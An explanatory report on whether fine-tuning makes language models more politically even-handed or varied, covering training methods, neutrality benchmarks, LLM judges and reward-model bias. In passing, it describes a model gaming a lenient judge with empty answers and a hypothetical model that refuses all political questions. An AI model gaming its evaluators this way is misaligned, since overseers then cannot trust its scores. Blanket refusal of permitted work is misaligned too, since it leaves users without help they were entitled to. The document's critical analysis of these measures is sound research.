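# Can fine-tuning make language models more neutral or more diverse? The claims and the evidence

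## What is claimed, and how does fine-tuning change a model?

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Developers build one in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which is fluent and contains many facts but is not much use for answering questions. The later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Fine-tuning is a broader term for any further training meant to change how an existing model behaves. The model's developer may do it before release, or a researcher may do it afterwards on a copy.

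Developers and researchers claim that fine-tuning can increase a model's viewpoint neutrality and its output diversity. Viewpoint neutrality is how evenly the model treats opposing positions on a contested question, giving each equal care, help and framing. Output diversity is how much its answers vary when people give it the same prompt many times.

Both claims are comparative. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI*, a 2025 Stanford HAI policy brief by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, argues that true political neutrality is impossible because a moderate opinion is itself a political position, and what looks neutral to one person looks slanted to another. The brief also argues that developers can approximate neutrality by degrees. So even if no model can be fully neutral, it is still possible to test whether fine-tuning made a model more neutral than before.

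The two claims are different, but they are easy to confuse because "balance" and "a variety of views" sound like the same thing. To see the difference, suppose someone opens sixteen new conversations with a model and asks in each one, "Should the city cap rents?"

### How a model arrives at an answer

The network gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. A token may be a whole word or part of one. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next word.

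A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less probable words. The program divides the scores by the temperature before it converts them to probabilities. At 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59; at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and the model will write nearly the same thing every time. At 10, the four words are almost equally probable. Raising the temperature is therefore an easy way to get variety, but it also makes the text worse, because the program more often picks from the many odd words that the model rates as improbable.

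The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, and each word's probability depends on the words before it. An answer about a rent cap that opens with "Yes" will mostly go on to defend the cap. Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability on answers that favour the cap and 10% on answers that oppose it. The chance that all sixteen conversations favour the cap is 0.9 to the sixteenth power, about 19%. If training moves the split to 99% and 1%, that chance rises to 85%. The model can still argue against the cap, but most people who test it sixteen times will not see it do so.

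### Four models, one question

Four hypothetical models respond differently. The balanced model gives the same answer in every conversation, explaining what tenants stand to gain, why builders might build less, and where the evidence is disputed. The switching model argues with conviction for the cap in eight conversations and against it in the other eight. The one-sided model argues for the cap in all sixteen. The declining model replies in all sixteen that it does not discuss political questions.

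Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, so a crude measure of diversity is the number of pairs in which the two answers take different stances.

| Model | Is a single answer balanced? | Pairs with different stances, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Yes | 0 |
| Switching | No | 64 |
| One-sided | No | 0 |
| Declining | There is nothing to balance | 0 |

The balanced model and the one-sided model get the same diversity count. The switching model scores much higher, although anyone who asks it once gets a partisan essay and cannot know that the next person will get the opposite one. An evaluator who averaged political slant over all sixteen answers would wrongly call the switching model neutral. The balanced model could also phrase its survey of the arguments in sixteen different ways, which would raise its lexical diversity (variation in wording) but leave its stance count at zero.

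Even-handedness, which the sixteen answers do not reveal, is the share of opposing pairs of requests that a model answers with comparable depth and quality. For example, someone might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of the cap and, in a separate conversation, for one against it. The balanced model might fail by writing eight hundred spirited words for the cap and three hundred hedged ones against. The one-sided model might still pass if it argues both sides equally well when asked. If the declining model refuses both essays, it treats the two sides identically but helps nobody, and its score depends on how the evaluator counts refusals.

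Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, considered some of these options when it first trained a model for character. *Claude's Character* (Anthropic, 2024) rejects training a model to hold "middle" views because this still teaches a single political outlook. That objection does not directly apply to the balanced model, since a survey of arguments is not a centrist opinion, though the choice of which arguments to include can introduce one. Anthropic also rejected training a model to disclaim all opinions when asked. Its objection, which does apply to the declining model, is that training leaves leanings in a model anyway, so the disclaimer would make the model look more objective than it is.

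In practice, training can increase one property while reducing the other. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) summarises work by Lake and colleagues in which alignment training made separate answers more alike, but also made each answer longer and included more perspectives in it. In the rent example, that is a move from the switching model towards the balanced one.

### What training changes

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its scores, and so changes the probabilities behind every later answer. The methods differ mainly in where the training signal comes from.

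Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. At each position in an example, the training program checks the probability the model gave to the word that comes next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and 0.22 for a probability of 0.8. The program then shifts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty. That average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the mix in the data. Sixteen balanced examples about rents therefore push the model towards balanced answers, while eight essays for the rent cap and eight against push it towards arguing for the cap in some answers and against it in others.

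The procedure can be aimed in either political direction. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) selects training answers using a reward with an adjustable political lean, then fine-tunes the model on them with SFT. At the extreme setting, answers are selected only to maximise, or minimise, a conservative-minus-liberal score.

A trainer also doesn't have to adjust every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a correction to some of the network's matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it takes far fewer numbers to store. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction to it needs 131,072, less than 1% as many. LoRA works with any of the training signals described here. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) used it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, to try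 to make the model's political answers more even-handed.

Good example answers are slow to write, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two. Preference training uses such comparisons, each made up of a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected one. In the older version, a separate network called the reward model is trained on these comparisons to score answers. In the usual formulation, an answer that scores one point above another should be preferred about 73% of the time. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the loop that follows, in which the language model generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

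The comparisons can also come from a model. For its character training, Anthropic had Claude write several responses to a message and rank them by how well they fitted a list of traits, then trained a preference model on the rankings. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal as the loop but, as Lambert explains, needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the accepted answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

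Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that fits the rent example closely, because it samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares them with each other. Suppose GRPO samples sixteen answers, and a scorer gives 1 to each of the four balanced answers and 0 to each of the twelve one-sided ones. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, so each balanced answer gets about +1.73 and each one-sided answer about −0.58. The update then makes balanced answers more likely and one-sided answers less likely.

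After enough rounds, all sixteen answers are balanced and every score equals the mean, so this reward no longer changes the model. The reward never depended on whether the answers differed from one another. A trainer who wants diversity has to build it into the data or the score, for instance by scoring an answer higher the more it differs from the rest of the group.

Trainers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference copy, to limit how far training for reward changes the model. The penalty is less common than it used to be, and Lambert notes that many adaptations of these methods for reasoning models omit it.

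A program can check a sum but not an essay on rents, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores answers against written criteria. The results depend a good deal on those criteria. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) gives its judge two labels, left leaning and right leaning, and tells it to return only the rating, so a balanced answer has no label of its own. Such a judge can detect a shift from one side to the other, but it is poorly suited to measuring whether a model has become more balanced.

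### Why the claims matter now

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order also tells the budget office to count disclosure of such judgments towards compliance, for example when a vendor publishes the system prompt or its evaluations.

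The budget office's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), followed in December. It requires matching terms in new contracts for language models and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Agencies that want more than the minimum paperwork may ask for the results of a vendor's own bias evaluations, and the memorandum's example is a test with pairs of prompts on political topics. Hickok (2026) objected in *Lawfare* that this lets vendors evaluate themselves.

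Agencies have since taken different approaches. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued template contract language on 20 October 2026 and treats compliance as mandatory. The General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from its contract clause, which took effect a day earlier. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards factual and objective answers, while the government keeps the right to run its own automated tests for bias.

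Neither the order nor the memorandum asks for varied answers. The diversity claim comes from a concern that people who write with the same few assistants will end up with much the same ideas and sentences. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites studies in which post-trained models gave more uniform outputs than their base models in summarization, reasoning and open-ended generation. These findings are about model outputs and don't show whether human writing is growing more alike as a result.

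### What a convincing demonstration needs

To show that training produced a vendor's good score, an experimenter has to test the same model before and after training, with the same prompts, temperature and number of samples. Two companies' models differ in size, data and hidden instructions, so a gap between their scores is weak evidence about any one training method. The choice of "before" model also matters, because an assistant may become more varied than it was last month and still be far less varied than the base model it came from. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* was able to track losses at each stage of post-training because the makers of Olmo 3, an open model family, release a copy of the model from each one.

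The second requirement is a comparison with prompting alone. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and a developer can put an instruction, called the system prompt, before the user's messages. If "set out the strongest case on each side" turns the one-sided model into the balanced one, then fine-tuning has to produce better results than that instruction, or at least achieve the same balance in cases where the instruction fails. Fine-tuning for diversity also has to be compared with other methods that take little compute. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), for example, recovers some diversity without training by restoring a chosen range of the network's layers to their pretrained weights.

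Finally, the model needs a held-out test whose topics, format or judge played no part in training. A model that has learned to open every answer on rents with "There are strong arguments on both sides" may score well with the judge used in training and still write a lopsided pair of essays on gun control. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* includes a good control for the effect of the training labels, a version of the model trained with the labels shuffled. But its 3,240 new prompt pairs follow the categories and task types of the Anthropic evaluation whose method it also uses for testing, so a gain on that test would not show how the model handles subjects or kinds of request absent from training. For diversity, the risk is that the model scores higher on the measure without becoming more diverse, so if the reward counted different words, the test should look for different meanings.

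## How is viewpoint neutrality measured, and do the measures agree?

Evaluators must define viewpoint neutrality before they can measure it. Some define it as scoring at the midpoint of a political quiz. Others look for equal help with opposing requests, arguments from both sides in a single answer, or equal approval from people who disagree. Which models count as neutral depends on the definition, both among the four hypothetical models in the rent example and among commercial models.

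### Political quizzes

The simplest method is to give a model a quiz written for people. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. On this test, a neutral model scores in the middle of both scales. The switching model could score there by taking left-wing positions on half of the propositions and right-wing positions on the rest. The balanced model could not give its usual answer, because the quiz has no neutral option.

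Researchers therefore tend to instruct the model to choose an answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that ten of the twelve earlier studies using the quiz had done so. Without the instruction, neither of the two GPT-4 versions they tried gave a usable answer to any proposition. In a sample of 100 unusable answers from ten models, 63% set out arguments on both sides. So the instruction often removed the balanced answers that a test of neutrality should detect.

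The models' answers also depended on small changes in wording and on the format of the response. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when the format was multiple choice but mostly disagreed when it had to write something like a blog post or an opinion piece.

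These models dated from 2023 and early 2024, and Röttger and colleagues thought that later ones might be steadier. Quizzes are still used, and Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports testing seven chatbots on quizzes that place people on a partisan scale. Such quizzes are also short, typically 20 to 65 questions according to *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026).

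A more elaborate version shows the model two US policy proposals at a time, from a list of 136, and makes it choose one. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, used this test to place models and American politicians on one axis. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0, near Joe Biden at −9.4; Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0, Grok 4.3 +3.0 and Donald Trump +9.7. The politicians' scores come from a language model's simulation of their preferences. Forced choice again led to refusals, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused so many of the closest comparisons that Phan and colleagues left it out.

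### Opposing requests in pairs

Evaluators can also compare how well a model helps people who disagree with each other, instead of measuring its opinions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Both prompts in a pair request the same kind of work from opposing political perspectives, and the nine kinds of work include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores the model on even-handedness (which here also covers engagement and strength of evidence), how often its answers include counterarguments or caveats, and how often it refuses.

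A model can pass the even-handedness test by filling in the same essay outline twice, with the same number of paragraphs and studies for each side. Most of the tasks also specify a side or a position, so the score is weak evidence of which views the model offers when someone simply asks whether the city should cap rents.

Phan and colleagues built a stricter paired test called Polarized Contrastive Pairs. It has 50 pairs of subjects, each with one that Americans associate with the left and one they associate with the right, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. Combining each pair with five templates, such as "Argue that…" and "Tell me how…", and four adjectives (good, bad, right and wrong) gives 1,000 paired queries.

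The first score, Sentiment Consistency, comes from an LLM judge that reads the two answers together. The judge has a list of 38 ways to slant a text, such as loaded words, selective sourcing and hedging only the inconvenient facts, and scores each pair 0 for no bias, 1 for slight bias or 2 for frequent bias. For the second score, Helpfulness Consistency, the judge rates each answer separately on how fully it does what the user asked. Both percentages are averages of scores on a three-point scale, so a Sentiment Consistency of 38% does not mean that 38% of pairs were free of slant.

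"Helpfulness Consistency" is a misleading name, because the metric measures average helpfulness. A model that helps one side fully and the other not at all would score 50%, and so would a model that half-helps both. To tell whether a model helps both sides equally, readers have to look at each side separately.

Phan and colleagues use two scores because a model can do well on either one without being both even-handed and helpful. A model that hedges every answer looks symmetrical but is unhelpful, while one that adopts the prompt's framing is helpful but can be slanted in every answer. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, comes close to the first case. It had the highest Sentiment Consistency of the commercial models they tested, 48.6%, and the lowest Helpfulness Consistency, 24.4%.

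The matching of subjects is a weakness. The grid pairs a request to describe how good systemic racism is with one about rugged individualism, and it pairs Hasan Piker with Nick Fuentes. An accurate writer might well describe the two members of such a pair differently, and the judge could count that difference as bias.

### One answer at a time

OpenAI's evaluation has no paired comparison. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic phrased with five slants that run from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and looks for five faults:

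- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing without a good reason

The balanced model should do well on this measure and the declining model badly. A model could lower its score on the third fault by attributing every opinion to "supporters" or "critics" while keeping the same selection of arguments, and the grader would catch this only if it noticed the selection. The rule on one-sided coverage exempts requests for a single side, so it would not penalize a lopsided pair of persuasive essays. Even the reference answers OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity score above zero, so zero isn't a realistic target.

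The Washington Post published a simpler test in June 2026. It put political questions to six chatbots, limited the answers to 30 words, and sorted each answer by whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Gab's Arya (a chatbot marketed to conservatives) in 50%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Claude gave both sides in the other 57%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in 7%. Each model answered thirty questions, so Claude and Grok differ by only one answer.

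Critics objected that a 30-word limit leaves little room for a second side. One of them reran the questions, removing the instructions step by step. With the original instructions, GPT-5.5 again gave left-only answers 80% of the time. The share fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the Post's formatting instructions. For Claude Opus 4.8, the shares were 38%, 17% and 9%. Another instruction told the models not to give "the essay" a title. The word "essay" may have pushed them towards arguing a case, though that effect was within the margin of error.

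The objection therefore holds for the size of the result, but it does not explain the whole result, because Gemini had the same limit and nearly always included both sides. The limit seems to have exposed a difference in what the models put first when they have room for only one argument.

The critic then addressed a separate complaint, about the choice of questions, by dropping those built on fringe positions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. GPT-5.5's left-only share fell again, to 16%. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, which the Post's method counts in its favour. The Decoder makes the related point that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

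The Post's categories also err in the other direction, because they count an answer as balanced if it mentions both sides, even if it plainly prefers one. When the critic had LLM judges look for any preference, the judges rated 73% of GPT-5.5's answers as leaning at least slightly left, compared with 30% of Claude's. Most of those GPT-5.5 answers also presented right-leaning arguments.

### Asking people on each side

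All the scores so far except the quiz results depend on somebody's view of what counts as slant. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes surveying people on both sides of a dispute and asking each person whether an answer fairly represents their view among others. The neutral answer is the one with "maximum equal approval", meaning that the same share of each side approves and that this share is as high as possible.

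Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned this into a definition that researchers can test. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|. Without the frontier requirement, an answer that both sides disliked equally could count as neutral, because its gap would be zero.

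They then collected ratings from 7,434 Americans on 20 disputed issues. The prompts came from Reddit posts, some of them angry, and the answers came from five commercial models. GPT-5.4 also wrote a version for each side and a balanced version with a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The balanced version scored 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals, and it was the neutral answer, as defined above, on 60% of issues. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers scored 0.60 and 0.72.

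Grok 4.1's ordinary answers had nearly equal average scores, 0.60 and 0.61, but were on the frontier for only 5% of issues. Opposite slants can cancel out in an average. For example, based on the published ratings, a model that gave GPT-5.4's liberal version half the time and its conservative version the other half would average about 0.61 and 0.62, nearly the same as Grok. Stray and colleagues found that Grok leaned towards liberals on abortion and towards conservatives on deportation, which is a reason to apply the definition issue by issue.

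The main results use agreement with "I approve of this AI response", a broader question than the one Stray first proposed. Answers to the two questions are closely correlated, but they differ on issues people feel strongly about. Approval was on average less than 10% lower for the balanced answer than for an answer on the person's own side, and agreement that the answer was "fair" was no more than 2% lower. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower. On school vouchers, one participant objected that "there are not two sides of this coin".

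A developer could probably train a model to produce the two-paragraph format without much effort, and raters might reward the format regardless of how good the arguments are. Stray expects people to withhold approval from an answer that leaves out their side's evidence. The 2026 study used only questions about values, so it did not test whether people also approve more of accurate answers.

Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' benchmarks for using opaque methods, reducing every issue to liberal versus conservative, and not using human evaluations. The complaint about opacity applies more to OpenAI, which published a simplified version of its grading instructions, than to Anthropic, which released its prompts and grading instructions in full.

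### The same models under several measures

The table below compares five commercial models. Phan and colleagues ran the tests in the first three columns and the last, including Anthropic's even-handedness test. The fourth column comes from the Washington Post and the fifth from Stray and colleagues. Higher numbers are better in the first three columns, and lower numbers are better in the fourth. In the last two, numbers closer to zero are better, and a minus sign means a lean towards liberals. Brackets mark a different version of the model.

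| Model | Even-handedness | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Left-only answers | Approval gap (conservatives minus liberals) | Policy axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% | 80% | −0.12 (GPT-5.4) | −8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% | 7% | −0.07 (Gemini 3 Flash) | refused |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% | 43% (Opus 4.8) | −0.06 (Opus 4.6) | −5.0 |
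| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% | 70% | no result | no result |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% | 40% | −0.01 (Grok 4.1) | +3.0 |

Two tests of the same property should rank models similarly. *BenchBrowser* (2026) applies this requirement, called convergent validity, to AI benchmarks in general. Even-handedness and Sentiment Consistency meet it, at least for these five models, which they rank in the same order apart from a tie between GPT-5.5 and Claude. Sentiment Consistency is stricter, because two answers can be comparably helpful and still contain several of the 38 kinds of slant. GPT-5.5 therefore scores 90% on Even-handedness but 38% on Sentiment Consistency.

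Even-handedness and the Post's test often rank models differently. The five models form ten pairs. The two tests rank the same model higher in five pairs and different models higher in four, and the remaining pair is tied, so it can't be compared. Gemini is the higher-ranked model in four of the five pairs where the tests agree. GPT-5.5 is near the top of one ranking and at the bottom of the other. Both results can be correct, because GPT-5.5 helps either side about equally well when a user requests an essay for a given side, but mostly gives the left's arguments when the user asks an open question and wants a short answer.

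Sentiment Consistency and Helpfulness Consistency disagree in six of the ten match-ups, mainly because they treat caveats differently. If a user asks for an argument that capitalism is bad and the model replies with a list of pros and cons, the helpfulness judge is told to score the reply zero. The Post's method would count the same reply as balanced.

Phan and colleagues isolated this effect by testing Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the system prompt about even-handedness that Anthropic adds on its chat website but not for developers who use the model directly. Adding the prompt raised Sentiment Consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% and lowered Helpfulness Consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%, with no change to the model's weights. Someone who quoted only one of these measures could therefore report either a large gain in neutrality or a loss.

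The wording of the request matters about as much. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90% on Helpfulness Consistency for prompts that began "Argue that" and 38% for prompts that ended "Don't hold back!" Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71% on Sentiment Consistency with "Argue that" and 18% with "Tell me how". The overall figures are averages over five templates, and a different mix could reorder the models. Röttger and colleagues' criticism of quizzes applies here too, although these answers are open-ended and the models are much newer.

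Grok's row needs the most caution. Sentiment Consistency was 47.4% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 25.2% for Grok 4.3, so the small approval gap of a 4.1 model may not hold for 4.3. On the same public test of even-handedness, Anthropic scored Grok 4 at 96% in 2025, while Phan and colleagues scored Grok 4.3 at only 53%. The set-up may explain more of this drop than the change of model does, because Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 score nearly the same on Polarized Contrastive Pairs (26.8% and 25.2% for sentiment, 74.2% and 71.5% for helpfulness). Anthropic ran Grok 4 with its system prompt and used Claude as the judge, whereas Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge.

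### How far to trust the judges

Anthropic checked its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having other models grade a sample of the same answers. On even-handedness, the judge agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%.

Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, because most pairs pass. The six models in Anthropic's test averaged about 90% on even-handedness. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the graded samples had a similar pass rate, the model judges agreed clearly more often than chance would predict, and the human graders only slightly more often.

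In the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, the judges differed most on Llama 4, the model with the lowest even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer noted only that the issue was complex and that people disagree, while Claude failed such pairs. A model trained against GPT-5's grades could therefore raise its score by giving empty answers.

Phan and colleagues repeated their evaluation with four judges. Under every judge, the model they had trained for consistency came first and its untrained version came last. They report that the ranking of models held, but some of the commercial models in between changed places. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% on Sentiment Consistency when it was the judge and 26.8% when Gemini 3.1 Pro was. The lower score put it last among the six commercial models in that comparison. Grok 4.3 was last under GPT-5.5 and third under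 Gemini.

Even a single judge can be inconsistent. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a benchmark on international conflicts, had Claude and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 score pairs of answers twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time. Each judge gave the same total both times for fewer than half of the pairs. Averaging the scores from the two orders reduces this problem. After averaging, the judges' rankings of the pairs by bias agreed more closely than their scores did, so a difference between two models scored by the same judge is safer evidence than either model's score alone.

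High agreement would still not make a measure valid, because judges can apply a rubric in similar ways while sharing a mistake. Language models learn from much the same text, and some of their errors about politics are skewed in one direction. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), models that classified news articles by political lean often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. The lower agreement among people may also be informative, if a conservative and a liberal see different faults in the same pair of essays.

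Checking whether a measure is valid requires an outside standard, and the most direct one is how people on both sides react. Surveys support part of the table. In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), about 10,000 Americans compared answers from 24 models without knowing which model had written them. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted, the same two extremes that the Post found a year later with newer versions. LLM judges could be checked in a similar way, by having them score the 1,600 answers that Stray and colleagues have released and seeing whether the answers they rate as neutral are the ones that both sides approved.

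## Does ordinary preference training push models to one political side?

Most of the commercial models compared above lean left on the measures that distinguish left from right. Preference training could cause this even if no developer intended it, because the reward reflects any political pattern in the choices of the people or LLM judges who compare answers.

A small difference in reward can have a large effect on a model's answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the model that training with a KL penalty aims for. The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β × r), then rescales the results so they add up to one. r is the answer's reward, and β is larger when the KL penalty is weaker. Suppose a model argues for a rent cap half the time and against it half the time, and the reward model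 scores the arguments for the cap 0.5 points higher. The share of answers for the cap rises to 62% if β is 1, and to 88% if β is 4.

### Rewards for truth

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, building on Santurkar and colleagues' finding that base models leaned right and moved left after fine-tuning. Preference data often rewards helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, which makes it hard to tell which of them causes the shift, so Fulay and colleagues tested truthfulness alone.

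They built reward models from three sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights. The training pairs each set a correct statement against an incorrect one, and came from four datasets:

- FEVER, on facts from Wikipedia
- SciQ, on school science
- TruthfulQA, on questions that tempt models into false answers
- a set of obvious facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote

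Each finished reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on matched topics. GPT-3.5 had written these.

Left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the gap usually grew with model size. Three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

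The lean varied considerably by topic. Each number in the table is the sum of the overall coefficient and the topic's coefficient in the researchers' regression. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different reward scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Topic | Trained on ordinary preferences | Trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
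| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

It is odd that training on science questions raises the score of statements in favour of unions. One possible explanation is political content in the truthfulness data. A keyword search found such content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, but the lean remained after Fulay and colleagues removed it from the data. Another possible explanation is style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more negations, a reward model could learn to give statements with negations lower scores. A simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words would pick up such a pattern. It reproduced the lean on the machine-written facts but not on the other three datasets.

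At least two explanations for the lean remain. The models may have learned in pretraining which side's claims tend to go with accepted facts, a possibility Fulay and colleagues raise for heavily politicised issues. The test statements may also be uneven. One pair sets equal rights for LGBTQ people against the claim that such rights "undermine traditional values", and a reward model that gives hostile wording lower scores would look left-leaning on that pair. A control reward model trained with the true and false labels shuffled would have helped show whether the lean comes from the truthfulness training or from the underlying Pythia models, because any lean in the control could not have come from rewarding truth.

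### What a reward model inherits

Later work makes the second source more plausible. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model to output a score. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They posed questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every token in its vocabulary as a reply. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based one gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom".

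On 27 prompts asking for the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and ranked words about relationships lower. On another 27 prompts, which asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as expected if the two groups value different things. The same contrast appears in the word probabilities of the pretrained models, before any preference training. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and found the difference "surprisingly durable". These results concern values such as love and freedom, not left and right, so they aren't direct evidence about political lean. But they show that a reward model can keep much of what it got from pretraining even after training on preference data.

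*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the opinions that reward models favor with those of survey respondents. Seven open reward models scored every option in 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys, and Elle used the softmax function to turn the scores into a distribution of opinion. The distributions best matched the answers of people from the American South with less formal education, and matched those of people with more extreme political ideologies less well. These results do not fit a simple left-wing bias. The ranking of party groups was similar across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.83.

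The method may explain some of this. If a reward model gives all the options nearly the same score, softmax produces a nearly flat distribution, which is closer to the answers of a group whose members disagree with one another than to those of committed partisans. Some of these reward models may therefore have scored the options about equally rather than rewarded moderate views. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may differ.

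Elle also prompted reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, to try to change how closely they matched that group. The prompts had very small effects, and most reward models matched the group better without them.

### From the reward model to the trained model

Users never see a reward model, so its lean matters only if training passes it on to the language model. *From Constitutions to Control* tests this directly, using gender bias that the researchers added on purpose. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one in which women hold at least 90% of the positions and one in which they hold at most 10%. In a set of preference labels, the researchers flipped each label that went against the gender stereotype, with a probability they varied from 0 to 1. They trained reward models on these labels, used the reward models to choose the best answers for 1,000 other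 cases, and fine-tuned language models on the chosen answers.

Flipping more labels made the resulting model recommend the stereotypical job more often in new cases. The bias also carried over to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. So a model can learn a bias from its reward model and apply it to a subject where nobody introduced it.

A different reward, a weighted sum of scores on 89 written criteria, mostly prevented this. One criterion measured whether an answer would have been different for a person of another gender, but not which gender benefited. The biased labels therefore could not directly raise the scores of stereotypical answers.

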